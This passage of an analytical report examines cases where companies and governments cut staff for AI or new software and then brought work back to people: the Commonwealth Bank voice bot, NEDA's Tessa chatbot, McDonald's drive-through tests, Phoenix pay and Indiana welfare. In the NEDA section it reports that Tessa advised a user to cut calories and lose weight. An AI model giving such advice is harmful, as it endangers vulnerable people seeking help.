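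By 21 August, the bank had reversed its decision. In a statement quoted in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025), it blamed an initial assessment that "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologised and let the staff keep their current roles, be redeployed or leave. The statement did not mention call volumes.

News reports often run together what the bank said and what others said about it. The table separates them.

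| Statement | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The 45 roles were not redundant, and the assessment was an error | The bank, publicly |
| The bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week | The bank, as reported by the union and the press |
| The bot went live in June 2025 | The union |
| Calls rose, and the bank used overtime and team leaders | The union; the *Australian Financial Review* reported that the bank conceded the rise |
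| Management had not properly considered that the rise would last for months | The union only |
| The bank withheld its evidence, risk assessment and selection method | The union only |
| Some of the jobs offered back were different jobs | One affected employee |

The concession about rising calls is the most important of these, and most readers learn of it second-hand. Lee, in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, and HR Leader both attribute it to the *Australian Financial Review*. The outlets also disagree on whether the reduction of 2,000 calls was a result or a forecast. Lee writes that the bank insisted the bot had achieved it, whereas The Market Online writes that the bot "was expected to" achieve it. Presenting a measured fall that had not happened would be a more serious mistake than making a forecast that turned out wrong.

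On a third reading, both sides were right. Suppose the bank receives 350,000 calls in a normal week, demand rises by 2% for reasons unrelated to the bot, and the bot removes 2,000 calls. The bank then takes 355,000 calls, so staff are busier than before even though the bot has reduced their load. The bank could have reported the bot's savings honestly and still misjudged how many staff it needed, because that number depends on all the calls that arrive.

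### Two thousand calls and 45 jobs

Even if the bot did save 2,000 calls a week, that looks far too few to replace 45 people. A full-time week in Australia is 38 hours, so 45 employees work about 1,710 hours a week. Each call would have to last about 51 minutes to fill that time, or about 26 minutes if employees spent only half their paid hours on calls. At six minutes each, 2,000 calls take 200 hours, which is a week's work for about five people, or perhaps ten once breaks, training and idle time are included.

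The reduction of 2,000 calls a week was also small relative to the bank's total volume. ChannelLife Australia reported in July 2026 that the bank's contact centre handles about 50,000 calls a day. That makes 250,000 to 350,000 a week, depending on whether the figure applies at weekends, so the reduction was less than 1% of the total. A week with demand 1% above normal would have hidden the whole effect. The 45 roles were about 2% of the 2,400 contact-centre staff that Information Age reported.

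This arithmetic could be unfair to the bank in two ways. The bot may have shortened the remaining calls by sending people to the right specialist the first time, which a count of avoided calls would not show. Some of the 45 may also not have been answering phones. Rose reports in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI* that one of them, Kathryn Sullivan, had spent several years writing scripts and testing responses for a chatbot called Bumblebee. Her position could have become unnecessary when that project ended, whatever happened to call volumes. Even if the bank had such reasons, it gave the public a different one.

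### What the bank could have known

Before announcing the cut, the bank had, or could easily have got, the following:

- **The length of its observation period.** If the bot went live in June, the bank had watched it for between four and eight weeks. Some repeat contacts take longer than that to appear, and so would a lasting change in demand.
- **The same weeks in earlier years.** June and July straddle the end of Australia's financial year, when people need statements and tax information from their bank. No source says that this caused the rise in calls, but a comparison of July with May could not have ruled it out. Call records from 2023 and 2024 would have shown the usual pattern.
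- **A rise that was already under way.** The union's account is that management failed to consider that an increase "would continue over a number of months". If so, the bank may have seen the rise and taken it for a temporary one.
- **Overtime and vacancies.** A team that needs overtime does not obviously have 45 people too many. Payroll records would have settled whether the members' reports were typical. The 220 open frontline roles pointed the same way, though many may have been in branches.
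- **A quality measure.** The bank's public case was about volume and speed. In Commonwealth Bank (2024), it credited AI messaging in its app with helping to reduce call waiting times by 40%, and in July 2025 it called the new technology "easier and faster" for customers. Neither statement gives the share of callers who got their problem solved, or who rang again.

The bank could also have left a random tenth of callers on the old system for a few weeks. Seasonal changes would have affected both groups equally, so the difference between them would have measured the bot's effect. With 50,000 calls a day, even a small group would have produced a usable answer quickly.

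The easiest check was to ask the staff. Team leaders who were taking calls themselves knew the phones were busy, and their reports reached the union within days. Employees facing redundancy have an obvious reason to say they are needed, so their word alone should not decide the matter, but it was a good reason to look at the call records before sending out the notices.

### What the bank has done since

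At the bank's annual meeting on 15 October 2025, Sullivan told the directors that not all the jobs offered back were the ones people had lost. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, replied, "We made a mistake." Sullivan had already decided not to return. Finance Sector Union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues* reports that the bank kept 11 more roles in other departments, but does not indicate that AI was the reason for cutting them.

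A second dispute at the Commission, about offshoring, ran at the same time and is easy to confuse with the voice bot dispute. It concerned 283 job cuts in technology and retail banking that the bank had announced in June 2025. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA held to account*, the Commission directed the bank to carry out a review, which found that two of the roles were going offshore, and the bank withdrew 30 job advertisements in India. This evidence bears on the honesty of the bank's redundancy process, not on whether the bot worked.

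The bank has not retreated from AI. In February 2026, it published an account of how it develops and manages the technology. *Jobs Bloodbath* (Raphael, 2026) reported that later that month it cut 300 jobs and announced a A$90 million programme to retrain staff. By July, the bank was preparing to extend an AI agent for sorting customer service requests beyond its retail bank to other divisions, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. It cut 176 technology jobs the same month and denied that they were going overseas. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that cuts were expected to total 1,000 jobs by the end of 2026. The cuts have several causes, and nobody has published a breakdown showing how many were due to AI.

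In *The AI future Australia chooses to build*, the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn (2026), wrote that capability, resilience and customer outcomes should guide such decisions, "not cost alone". He also warned against letting "caution become delay". The bank had promised in August 2025 to review its internal processes, and the result of that review would be more informative than either statement. It would show whether a manager who proposes a cut must now forecast total calls, and who checks the forecast.

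### What company self-reports cannot show

In its earnings report for the first quarter of 2025, Klarna wrote that there had been "no drop in consumer satisfaction" after the assistant's launch. Its chief executive told Bloomberg in May 2025 that quality had fallen. Both statements can be true. Suppose that 90 of every 100 customers have simple problems and their satisfaction rises from 80% to 85%, while satisfaction among the ten with complicated problems falls from 80% to 35%. The average is still 80%, so a company can publish it accurately for years while the customers who most need help get much worse service.

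Klarna's figure, "the work of 853 agents," is even harder to check. Like the 28 specialists' worth of work credited to WellSpan's AI agent, it does not measure how much work employees were spared. Klarna's use of contractors also complicates the count, because the people who lose work may never have been on the company's payroll.

Companies also choose when to make public statements, which is a reason to treat both their claims and their admissions with suspicion. Klarna made its boldest claims while preparing for its September 2025 public share sale, and Leggett wondered how much of the story was about appearances before the sale. Siemiatkowski conceded "lower quality" while recruiting for a new kind of human service, and the Commonwealth Bank apologised four days before another hearing at the Commission. The apology ended an embarrassing argument, but the bank cited "all relevant business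 considerations" without saying which ones it had left out.

The union's statements have the opposite bias and some of the same gaps. The union was trying to save its members' jobs and recruit new members, and it published no call counts. Its members could see queues, overtime and team leaders answering phones, but not the whole bank's call volume or what it would have been without the bot. Still, the bank could have used its own records to refute the union's specific claim that calls were rising, and it dropped the cuts instead. That makes the claim believable, but the bot may have failed, worked as designed during a busy winter, or had too small an effect to notice.

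## Other reported reversals, and how well each is documented

Lists of companies that regretted replacing people with AI tend to repeat the same few names. Quartz groups the Commonwealth Bank with Ford and IBM as firms that reversed AI-driven job cuts. Other accounts of failed automation add McDonald's, Salesforce, Air Canada and the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). To count as a rollback like the bank's, an organisation must have removed customer service or clerical staff because of AI, or planned to, and then given the same work back to people. NEDA and McDonald's do not meet all of these conditions, but their cases provide the best record of what someone could have known beforehand.

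### Tessa and the closed helpline

NEDA ran a helpline for more than 20 years. Six paid employees and about 200 volunteers answered nearly 70,000 calls in a year, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. On 31 March 2023, the chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers by email that the helpline would close and that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to a "fully automated resource" called Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that when Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

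Tessa had already been through a randomised trial, a stricter test than anything Klarna or the Commonwealth Bank has described. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports the trial, which assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either Tessa or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group, but the difference at six months was small, at 0.19 standard deviations. An effect of that size means that about 58% of the women who used Tessa would do better than the average woman on the waiting list. The odds of staying free of an eating disorder were about twice as high with Tessa. Tessa made no difference to depression or anxiety.

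That is decent evidence for a prevention programme, but a helpline does a different job and serves different people. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe developing Tessa for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk but not yet ill. They excluded anyone who screened positive for an eating disorder and told those people how to reach NEDA's helpline. NEDA then closed the helpline that the researchers had relied on to serve the people they excluded.

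The task was different too, because Tessa led users through eight scripted conversations in a fixed order, whereas a person who contacts a helpline chooses the subject. The trial compared Tessa with a waiting list, so it could show that Tessa was better than nothing, but not that it was as good as a trained volunteer. Another group later built a scripted chatbot for people waiting for treatment and ran a new randomised trial for that use, *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*. NEDA would have needed a similar trial for its helpline.

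### Who changed Tessa

The software had also changed since the trial. People had written every reply in the tested version in advance, but that version was still unsafe at first. When Tessa asked one user for a healthy eating goal and the user answered "Don't eat", Tessa congratulated the user on their hard work. Chan and colleagues found such exchanges by reading transcripts every month, and replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording. In the last 12 weeks, they reviewed 26,305 user comments and found only a few minor errors. They spent at most 60 hours on the reviews over six months, and recommended continuing them after the program was finished because later changes could introduce new faults.

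NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, according to Futurism. Later that year Cass, which operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it. NEDA also told Cheddar News that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". An outsider cannot settle this without the contract. If Thompson is right, NEDA announced that it would rely on Tessa without knowing that the software had changed. Either way, the trial had tested only the earlier version.

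Generative AI may not explain all of the bad advice. In October 2022, NEDA forwarded a complaint from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, that Tessa had steered her away from "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said that this text was scripted. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead Tessa's development, said that her team had not written it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* also argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because an AI algorithm sorted users' messages by tone. But that algorithm only selected among replies that people had written. It sometimes picked the wrong one, but it could not make up a diet plan.

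NEDA had several warnings before Maxwell's screenshots. It knew about Ostroff's complaint five months before the March email. Rauws said NEDA also reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023, though Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. After the email, a volunteer, Faith Fischetti, asked Tessa some of the questions she heard most often on the helpline, and told KFF Health News that it replied with unrelated links. NEDA could have run the same check in an afternoon before announcing the closure.

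It is less clear that NEDA closed the helpline because of AI. The helpline's staff had voted to unionise. Fortune (2023) reported that NEDA denied any connection and cited growing legal liability and waiting times. An earlier Fortune article quoted a union member who wrote that the closure "isn't really about a chatbot". NEDA later described the helpline and Tessa as two separate decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the email announcing a pivot from one to the other. The work did not return to people. In June 2023 Thompson listed a screening tool, a resource map and programmes still in development, but no reopened helpline. This is not a rollback by the definition used for the other cases, but it was worse than one for the people who needed help, because they had lost both the helpline and the chatbot.

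### Voice ordering at McDonald's, from 85% to 90%

McDonald's published no final results from its test with IBM, but some accuracy figures came out during the test. In June 2021 the chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, told investors that the system was about 85% accurate and could take about 80% of orders at ten restaurants, according to *McDonald’s tests automated drive-thru order-taking in Chicago area* (Ruggless, 2021). If the 85% refers to the orders the system took, it got about 68% of all orders right without help. A year later, Restaurant Dive reported that BTIG, a financial firm, estimated accuracy in the low 80s at 24 Illinois restaurants. McDonald's wanted at least 95% before using the system more widely.

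Accuracy had therefore not improved as the test grew. In 2021, Kempczinski had warned of a "big leap" from ten restaurants to 14,000 with different menus, promotions and dialects. He also said that employees kept taking over as soon as a customer hesitated, so McDonald's trained them to hold back. The share of orders that a system completes alone thus depends partly on how readily employees step in.

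Videos of mistakes made the test famous. In one that Fortune (2023) quoted, a customer complained that the system had rung up nine sweet teas. Such videos show that errors happened but are poor evidence of how often. The accuracy rate of 82% is more useful, because it means that a restaurant taking 500 orders a day this way would get 90 wrong.

According to published figures, McDonald's system missed the company's accuracy target in 2022, and McDonald's only ever used it in a little over 100 of its nearly 14,000 US restaurants. The problem was therefore visible in an ordinary technical measure. However, *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) counts the system among those that did well on technical measures and then failed in practice.

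There is therefore a good case that the test worked as a trial should. McDonald's had a target, used the system in less than 1% of its US restaurants, and stopped, and no account of the test describes employees losing their jobs. The main objection is that stopping took so long. The shortfall was known by 2022, yet the company kept the system for two more years and added restaurants, while customers put up with the errors. It had some reason to continue, since BTIG thought the technology was improving fast enough for wider use by the end of 2022. But a stopping date or a minimum accuracy would have forced an earlier decision.

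McDonald's kept pursuing voice ordering. In its June 2024 memo, the company cited "successes to date" and promised to decide on a future system by the end of the year, according to Restaurant Business. Fortune (2024) noted that Taco Bell embraced the same kind of technology about a month later. By June 2026, McDonald's was testing a new assistant, Archy, which it developed with Google, at five US restaurants. A franchise owner quoted in ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) said that Archy had completed 90% of orders without passing them to a person. In September, the company said Archy's accuracy was above 90% and announced a US rollout starting in 2027. PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) points out that nobody has audited the company's figures.

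The two 90% figures measure different things. The franchise owner's figure is a containment rate, which counts every order completed without an employee stepping in, even a mistaken one for nine sweet teas. If both figures are right, and the accuracy figure covers the orders Archy completes alone, Archy gets about 81% of all orders right without help. That would be a clear improvement on 68% in 2021.

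It is still unclear whether Archy meets the old target of 95%. McDonald's may have lowered the target or changed how it measures accuracy. It may also expect other equipment, such as the scales that detect missing items before a bag leaves the window, to catch some mistakes. The old target may also have been stricter than necessary. Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Intouch Insight in which drive-throughs with AI got 83% of orders right, compared with 87% for the industry as a whole, and were about 21 seconds faster. The article warns that these figures are not comparable with the company's.

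Other chains are further along with voice ordering. At Checkers & Rally's, voice AI takes 1.1 million orders a month, and orders needing an employee have halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). So the end of the IBM test was a poor guide to whether voice ordering would work two years later.

McDonald's next decision will be about staff. Its chief financial officer, Ian Borden, said that Archy could save at least 50 hours of labour a week in a typical restaurant, but that the company did not intend to cut staffing (Durbin, 2026, *McDonald’s bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover*). Across nearly 14,000 restaurants, that comes to about 700,000 hours a week. Franchisees run most of the restaurants, and some may prefer a smaller payroll. But if one order in ten needs a person, those orders will arrive at unpredictable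 moments, and someone has to be free to take them. An employee who listens for problems while preparing food can do that, so a restaurant that cuts that position would have no one to take those orders.

### Ford's 350 engineers

The more detailed reports do not support the claim by Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, and Ziegler (2026), in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*, that Ford fired many of its engineers in favour of AI. Ford took on the 350 over three years, from suppliers as well as from its own former staff (Fortune, 2026), and some were promotions (The Next Web, 2026). Charles Poon, the Ford vice president whose remarks started the coverage, was vague about why the earlier engineers had left. They may have retired, taken a payout or lost their jobs in cuts unrelated to AI.

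The engineers now lead quality reviews, so some of the old work came back. They also train junior staff and reprogram the AI tools, which is partly new work. None of these tasks is customer service or clerical work.

Ford is still useful evidence about readiness. Poon said the company had wrongly expected that giving AI its design requirements would produce a high-quality product, and Outlook Business reports that Ford had not preserved its experienced engineers' knowledge before many of them left. A company can check for this problem in advance by asking what its experienced staff look for that isn't documented. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, concludes that Ford, IBM and the Commonwealth Bank never found the technology incapable of the work. That conclusion is too favorable to Ford's tools, which missed faults that experienced engineers would have caught.

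### IBM and Salesforce

IBM's HR assistant, AskHR, answers 94% of employees' questions without passing them to a person. IBM has also announced that it will triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. Quartz presents the hiring plan as a consequence of the automation, as if IBM had automated its HR department, run into trouble with the other 6% of questions, and started hiring again.

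The connection is weak. The hiring covers all of IBM's business units, and its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, gave a different reason, that a company without junior staff now will have no experienced staff in a few years. She also said the new hires would do jobs "that we're being told AI can do", so the plan is some evidence against replacing junior staff with AI. But neither Quartz nor Illingworth says how many HR employees AskHR displaced, or shows that any of those jobs were restored. The plan to "triple" hiring is also hard to interpret without the number IBM started from.

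The 94% is a containment rate, so it doesn't measure how many questions AskHR answered well or how much work is left. If the simple requests used to take an HR employee 3 minutes each and the difficult ones 30, AskHR would handle 94% of the requests but only 61% of the work. IBM may well have planned for this, in which case AskHR is a success and IBM had nothing to reverse.

Salesforce is the weakest case. It cut customer support, but the only evidence that it reversed those cuts is a sentence in The Washington Times (2026), which reported that Salesforce, IBM, Google and Meta had added "undisclosed numbers of workers in redefined roles" to help steer their AI services. People who supervise an AI system are not doing the support work that Salesforce cut, and the number it hired is undisclosed.

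### Air Canada's liability

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information about fares that its chatbot had given a customer. The case bears on whether to let a system answer customers without review, because the company has to account for the cost of honouring wrong answers. It is not a rollback, since no employee lost or regained a job. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues list the case alongside a parcel company's chatbot that swore at a customer and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Those were also failures of output, and their paper describes no staffing change after either.

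### What remains of the list

| Case | Staff removed because of AI? | Same work returned to people? | Service or clerical work? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEDA | Disputed | No sign of it by June 2023 | Yes | Good: a trial, an email, and statements from both sides |
| McDonald's | None reported | Yes, in the test restaurants | Yes | Fair: a memo and partial accuracy figures |
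| Ford | Not established | In part | No | Fair: an executive's account |
| IBM | No number given | Not shown | HR work is, but the new hiring covers every unit | Weak: two unrelated facts |
| Salesforce | Support cuts, with no link to later hiring | Not shown | Yes | Very weak: one sentence, no numbers |
| Air Canada | No | No | Yes | Good, but only on liability |

Of the eight cases on the popular list, only the Commonwealth Bank clearly meets all three conditions. Klarna qualifies in part, and none of the other six meets all three. Quartz goes beyond the evidence even on the bank, writing that its bot "buckled under the workload" and generated a surge in calls. The evidence shows only that calls rose while the bot was in use.

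This does not mean that rollbacks are rare. Lucy Beaumont, an executive at the employment-testing company SHL, told Bussewitz that companies do not always publicise them, and The Washington Times found no reliable national count. The list would miss a service company that quietly rehired 20 people, but it can include a famous brand because of an ambiguous hiring announcement. It also cannot show what share of deployments are rolled back, because the people who compile such lists do not count the deployments that lasted. Employer surveys are at least designed to include unpublicised cases.

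The number of articles adds little evidence, because so many of them repeat the same remarks by Poon and LaMoreaux. Some of the original job cuts may also have had little to do with AI. Quartz mentions "AI-washing", in which a company blames AI for layoffs it made for other reasons. If such a company later rehires, it may have misjudged its sales or budget, and the rehiring doesn't show whether the AI was ready.

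## Audits and court records: Canada's payroll system and Indiana's welfare offices

Outsiders cannot check the Commonwealth Bank's call counts or read the contract behind NEDA's chatbot. Two older government projects left a much better record, because auditors and courts obtained documents written before anyone knew how the projects would end. Canada's Auditor General studied the emails of ten senior executives, including the three in charge of Phoenix, a payroll system launched in 2016. In Indiana, a six-week trial examined the state's attempt to move welfare applications from local offices to call centres and the web. Neither project used a chatbot, but both governments handed clerical work to new software and a reorganised workforce, and both later added people to do that work.

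### A plan for fewer pay advisors

In 2009, the Canadian government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes two linked projects. One moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The other gave all 101 departments new software, a commercial package that IBM customised. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that administers the government's payroll, ran both.

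The plan eliminated about 1,200 posts for pay advisors, the specialists who process pay, answer employees' questions and correct errors. It created 550 posts in Miramichi, 460 of them for advisors, leaving about 740 fewer advisor posts overall. The other 55 departments kept about 800 advisors of their own. The government expected to save C$70 million a year, mainly because each advisor in Miramichi would handle far more employees.

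### Cutting the software to fit the budget

The Treasury Board, which approves government spending, had set aside C$155 million for the software. In spring 2012, IBM told the department the software would cost C$274 million. The Phoenix executives worked with IBM to shrink the project rather than ask for more money. They dropped some functions, left others untested, assigned fewer people and shortened the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two.

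The executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions. These included processing retroactive pay, such as money owed to someone who had been standing in for a superior, and automatically calculating raises for people filling in this way. The executives planned to add these functions only after all 101 departments had moved to Phoenix.

Each function left out meant more work for advisors to do by hand. But the executives never checked whether the smaller system could still replace the same number of people, and they didn't recalculate the savings or the number of advisors. On the government's own figures, the missing C$119 million equalled about 20 months of expected savings, so a complete system could still have paid for itself fairly quickly. Trimming a project to fit its budget is ordinary management, though, and asking for 77% more money might have ended this one.

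### Failed tests and a cancelled pilot

The department had listed 984 functions that advisors would need at launch. The auditors reviewed 111 of them and found that 30 were missing from the system. Of the other 81, 20% had failed the department's tests, and nobody retested them before launch. So about 65 of the 111, or 59%, were in the system and had passed. The auditors do not describe the 111 as a random sample, so the percentage may not hold for the whole list. It also gives a trivial function the same weight as one that thousands of people depend on. Retroactive pay was among the missing functions, though, and its absence led to more errors and more outstanding requests.

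The department also never tested Phoenix as a whole. It asked six departments and agencies to have their advisors join a final round of tests, gave them vague instructions, and did not complete the round. Four of the six later told the auditors they hadn't known what counted as a pass.

A pilot could have made up for much of this. One department was to try a live version of Phoenix while the old system kept paying people. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because critical functions had major defects, the system was unstable, and rescheduling would have delayed the launch. They did not assess what they would lose by cancelling it.

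The reasons for cancelling the pilot already showed that Phoenix was not reliable enough to try in one department, eight months before it had to serve 34, but the executives treated this as a scheduling problem.

### What the pay centre's numbers implied

The clearest warning was the staff's productivity. Before centralisation, an advisor handled the pay files of 184 employees on average. The department expected 200 after the move to Miramichi and at least 400 once Phoenix was running, but by July 2015 it knew that advisors in Miramichi were handling about 150.

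Miramichi would eventually be responsible for 184,000 employees. Dividing that number by each rate gives the advisors needed:

| Files per advisor | Where the rate comes from | Advisors needed for 184,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Forecast with Phoenix | 460 |
| 200 | Forecast after centralisation | 920 |
| 184 | Measured before centralisation | 1,000 |
| 150 | Measured in Miramichi, July 2015 | 1,227 |

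The centre had 460 advisors. At the rate they were working, it would need about 770 more once the last files arrived, so Phoenix would have had to save that much work immediately. The advisors were already behind, because the department had sent them 92,000 files and they could manage about 69,000. Outstanding requests were rising before anyone used the new software.

Some of this shortfall might have been temporary, because many experienced advisors had declined to move to Miramichi and their new replacements would probably have become faster. But even at the old rate of 184 files, the centre would have been 540 advisors short, and the software meant to close that gap had lost more than 100 functions. The executives sent the other 92,000 files without hiring more advisors or lowering the forecast.

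The department had removed experienced staff before the software could do any of their work, the reverse of the usual order. Its deputy minister, Arianne Reza (2026), told Parliament's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* that Phoenix failed because the government underestimated how hard it would be to change the organisation and the software at the same time. That is fair, but the problem was easier to see than her description suggests. The July 2015 measurement covered centralisation alone, since Phoenix was not yet running.

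### Warnings that stopped below the top

In the last weeks before launch, several groups checked whether Phoenix was ready. Departments filled in checklists, and some reported that hundreds of employees might get the wrong pay or none. Public Services and Procurement Canada turned the checklists into dashboards that rated the departments as ready, and later could not explain how it had calculated some of the ratings. It also hired the consultancy S.i. Systems to do an outside review. The Phoenix executives approved the questions and the interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The review concluded that Phoenix was ready, despite listing serious concerns about security and untested contingency plans.

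The Treasury Board's secretariat hired Gartner to do a more independent review because departments were worried. Gartner's report arrived on 11 February 2016, thirteen days before the launch. It warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time, and recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was simple and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider the report before they launched.

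Fourteen departments and agencies also raised concerns just before a meeting of senior officials on 29 January. The project's representatives told the meeting that Phoenix had more than 100 outstanding defects, but that staff could work around them by hand. They argued that a delay would require more funding, and that the government lacked the money and the pay advisors to keep the old system going. The early staff cuts had thus become an argument for launching. A delay would indeed have been expensive by then, and stopping would have cost less before the advisors left.

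The executives told their deputy minister on 18 February that everything was ready, without mentioning the major defects or Gartner's warnings. He had no independent source of information. Nobody recorded a formal decision to proceed. In all but one of the contingency plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem, so the plan offered almost no way to return to the old system.

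Phoenix went live in 34 departments on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. The auditors calculated that 30% of employees had an error in their pay on 6 April 2016, and 51% did a year later. By June 2017, employees were waiting for the government to process more than 494,500 pay requests.

### Bringing the people back

The department responded by hiring and training more advisors and opening satellite pay offices. HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts* reports that the department decided to keep 750 to 800 temporary employees, mainly advisors, at the pay centre until the end of December 2026. They alone outnumber the 650 posts that the original plan saved.

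Phoenix only partly explains the extra staff. The centre now serves more than 250,000 employees, who would need about 1,360 advisors at the old rate of 184 files each. The department also extended the contracts partly to handle paperwork for people leaving in a new round of government job cuts. But Phoenix has automated much less than its planners promised. In the four weeks to 25 March 2026, staff manually handled 79,000 of the 104,000 transactions the centre processed.

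By the definition used for the company cases, this is a rollback in which staff came back and the technology stayed. Canadian Press' *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch* (2026) puts the cost of launching and fixing the system at about C$5 billion. *Ten years after Phoenix*, by PIPSC, a union of government professionals, gives nearly the same sum but attributes all of it to responding to failures since 2017. If the union relied on official spending totals, it probably overstates the cost of the failures, because the C$937.5 million reported in the Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25* includes regular payroll work that any system would require. Even so, the total bill is about 40 times the C$119 million that the executives had cut functions to avoid requesting.

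Future estimates may be harder to check. In *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, PSAC, another public service union, objects to a Treasury Board recommendation to stop publishing the costs.

### Two ways to count a backlog

The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) found 233,653 pay transactions that were overdue on 30 September 2025, affecting 133,619 employees. Two-thirds of the transactions were more than a year old. In 2023, the department had set a target of clearing all transactions that old by March 2026, but by its own count 92,000 remained.

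On 24 September 2025, the department's public dashboard listed 186,000 transactions outside the service standard. The auditors' figure, from less than a week later, was about 26% higher. The department stops the clock while it waits for another department to supply or correct a document, and it doesn't count the time it spends checking its own work, although an unpaid employee is still waiting during both periods.

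The department reports that pay was 98.4% accurate at the end of 2025, while the auditors report that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay during the 2024–25 financial year. These figures may be compatible. An employee paid every two weeks gets 26 payments a year. If each payment has a 98.4% chance of being right and errors are independent, about 34% of employees will receive at least one wrong payment a year. An organisation that automates frequent transactions should therefore report both the share of transactions that go wrong and the share of people affected.

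### Warnings about Dayforce

The government plans to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, a commercial payroll and human resources system. The 2026 audit concluded that officials were managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate pay and value for money. It also identified three risks, which Hogan (2026) presented to Parliament in *Opening Statement of Karen Hogan, Auditor General of Canada*.

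First, officials had learned from Phoenix to simplify the government's pay rules before automating them, but talks with the unions had moved slowly. The department was therefore paying almost C$4 million a year for additions to Dayforce that could handle the existing rules. The audit counted three such additions, and by May 2026 the department planned nine. Phoenix has hundreds of customisations, according to the audit.

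The backlog is the second risk, because unresolved errors could move into the new system. The department is clearing the backlog for the first organisations to switch. This makes their launch safer, but organisations that switch later may be left with older errors.

The third risk is haste. In January 2026, the department moved the completion date up from 2034 to March 2031, partly to avoid paying for two systems for so long. That leaves less time for testing, training and clearing errors. The cost of running two systems is a legitimate concern, but similar reasoning led the Phoenix executives to launch without the old system as a backup.

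The auditors also found that the preliminary estimate of C$4.2 billion left out what departments would spend on switching, and that the department had no plan to measure whether Dayforce would process pay more cheaply than Phoenix. Without that measurement, nobody could later tell whether a staff cut had been justified.

In other respects the government has changed its methods. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) describes tests that calculate the same employees' pay in the old and new systems and compare the results. The first test cycle began in November 2025, well before the planned launch in 2027–28, and only three organisations will switch at first. This approach is close to what Gartner recommended for Phoenix in 2016.

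### Indiana moves its welfare offices to call centres

Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, had called the state's system for deciding who qualified for benefits "America's worst welfare system". On 27 December 2006, the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to replace it. People would apply online or by phone without having to meet a caseworker, and central staff would decide cases instead of county offices. About 1,500 state caseworkers moved to private employers working on the project. Staff scanned applicants' documents into an electronic file so any worker could pick up the next task on a case. Justice David (2016) recounts this history in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*.

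This division of labour resembles how many organisations now use AI agents, with software routing pieces of a case to whoever is free. Under the old arrangement, one caseworker knew the whole case, so the applicant knew whom to ask if a document went missing.

IBM started with a pilot in 12 counties. From the start, the call centre struggled, applications took too long, and staff did not follow the correct procedures. The state still approved an expansion, and the system eventually reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties. IBM and the state then paused the rollout while the state dealt with severe flooding.

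Officials were still praising the system in public. In May 2008, the head of the state's welfare agency told legislators that it was serving more people, and faster, than ever. That October, a senior official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a customer satisfaction survey. In December, Daniels called the new system "far better" than the old one.

Three months later the agency, under a new head, sent IBM a list of 36 problems. These included long waits, high staff turnover, letters that never arrived and scanned documents filed in the wrong category. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, reported similar complaints and found that the state was breaking federal rules. In October 2009, the state gave IBM notice that it was ending the contract.

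### How much human work came back

The state replaced IBM's system with a "hybrid" that kept online and phone applications, the electronic files and most of IBM's subcontractors. But county offices again decided who qualified, and applicants had more in-person contact with staff.

The Indiana Court of Appeals' 2018 ruling on damages itemises the cost of the change. The state had hired 48 eligibility workers in spring 2009, before it ended the contract, to rescue the original system. After ending the contract, it created 50 management posts to strengthen the county offices. The state also claimed $4.1 million for overtime and $3.7 million for new leases, and it paid the subcontractors over $103 million more than under the original arrangement.

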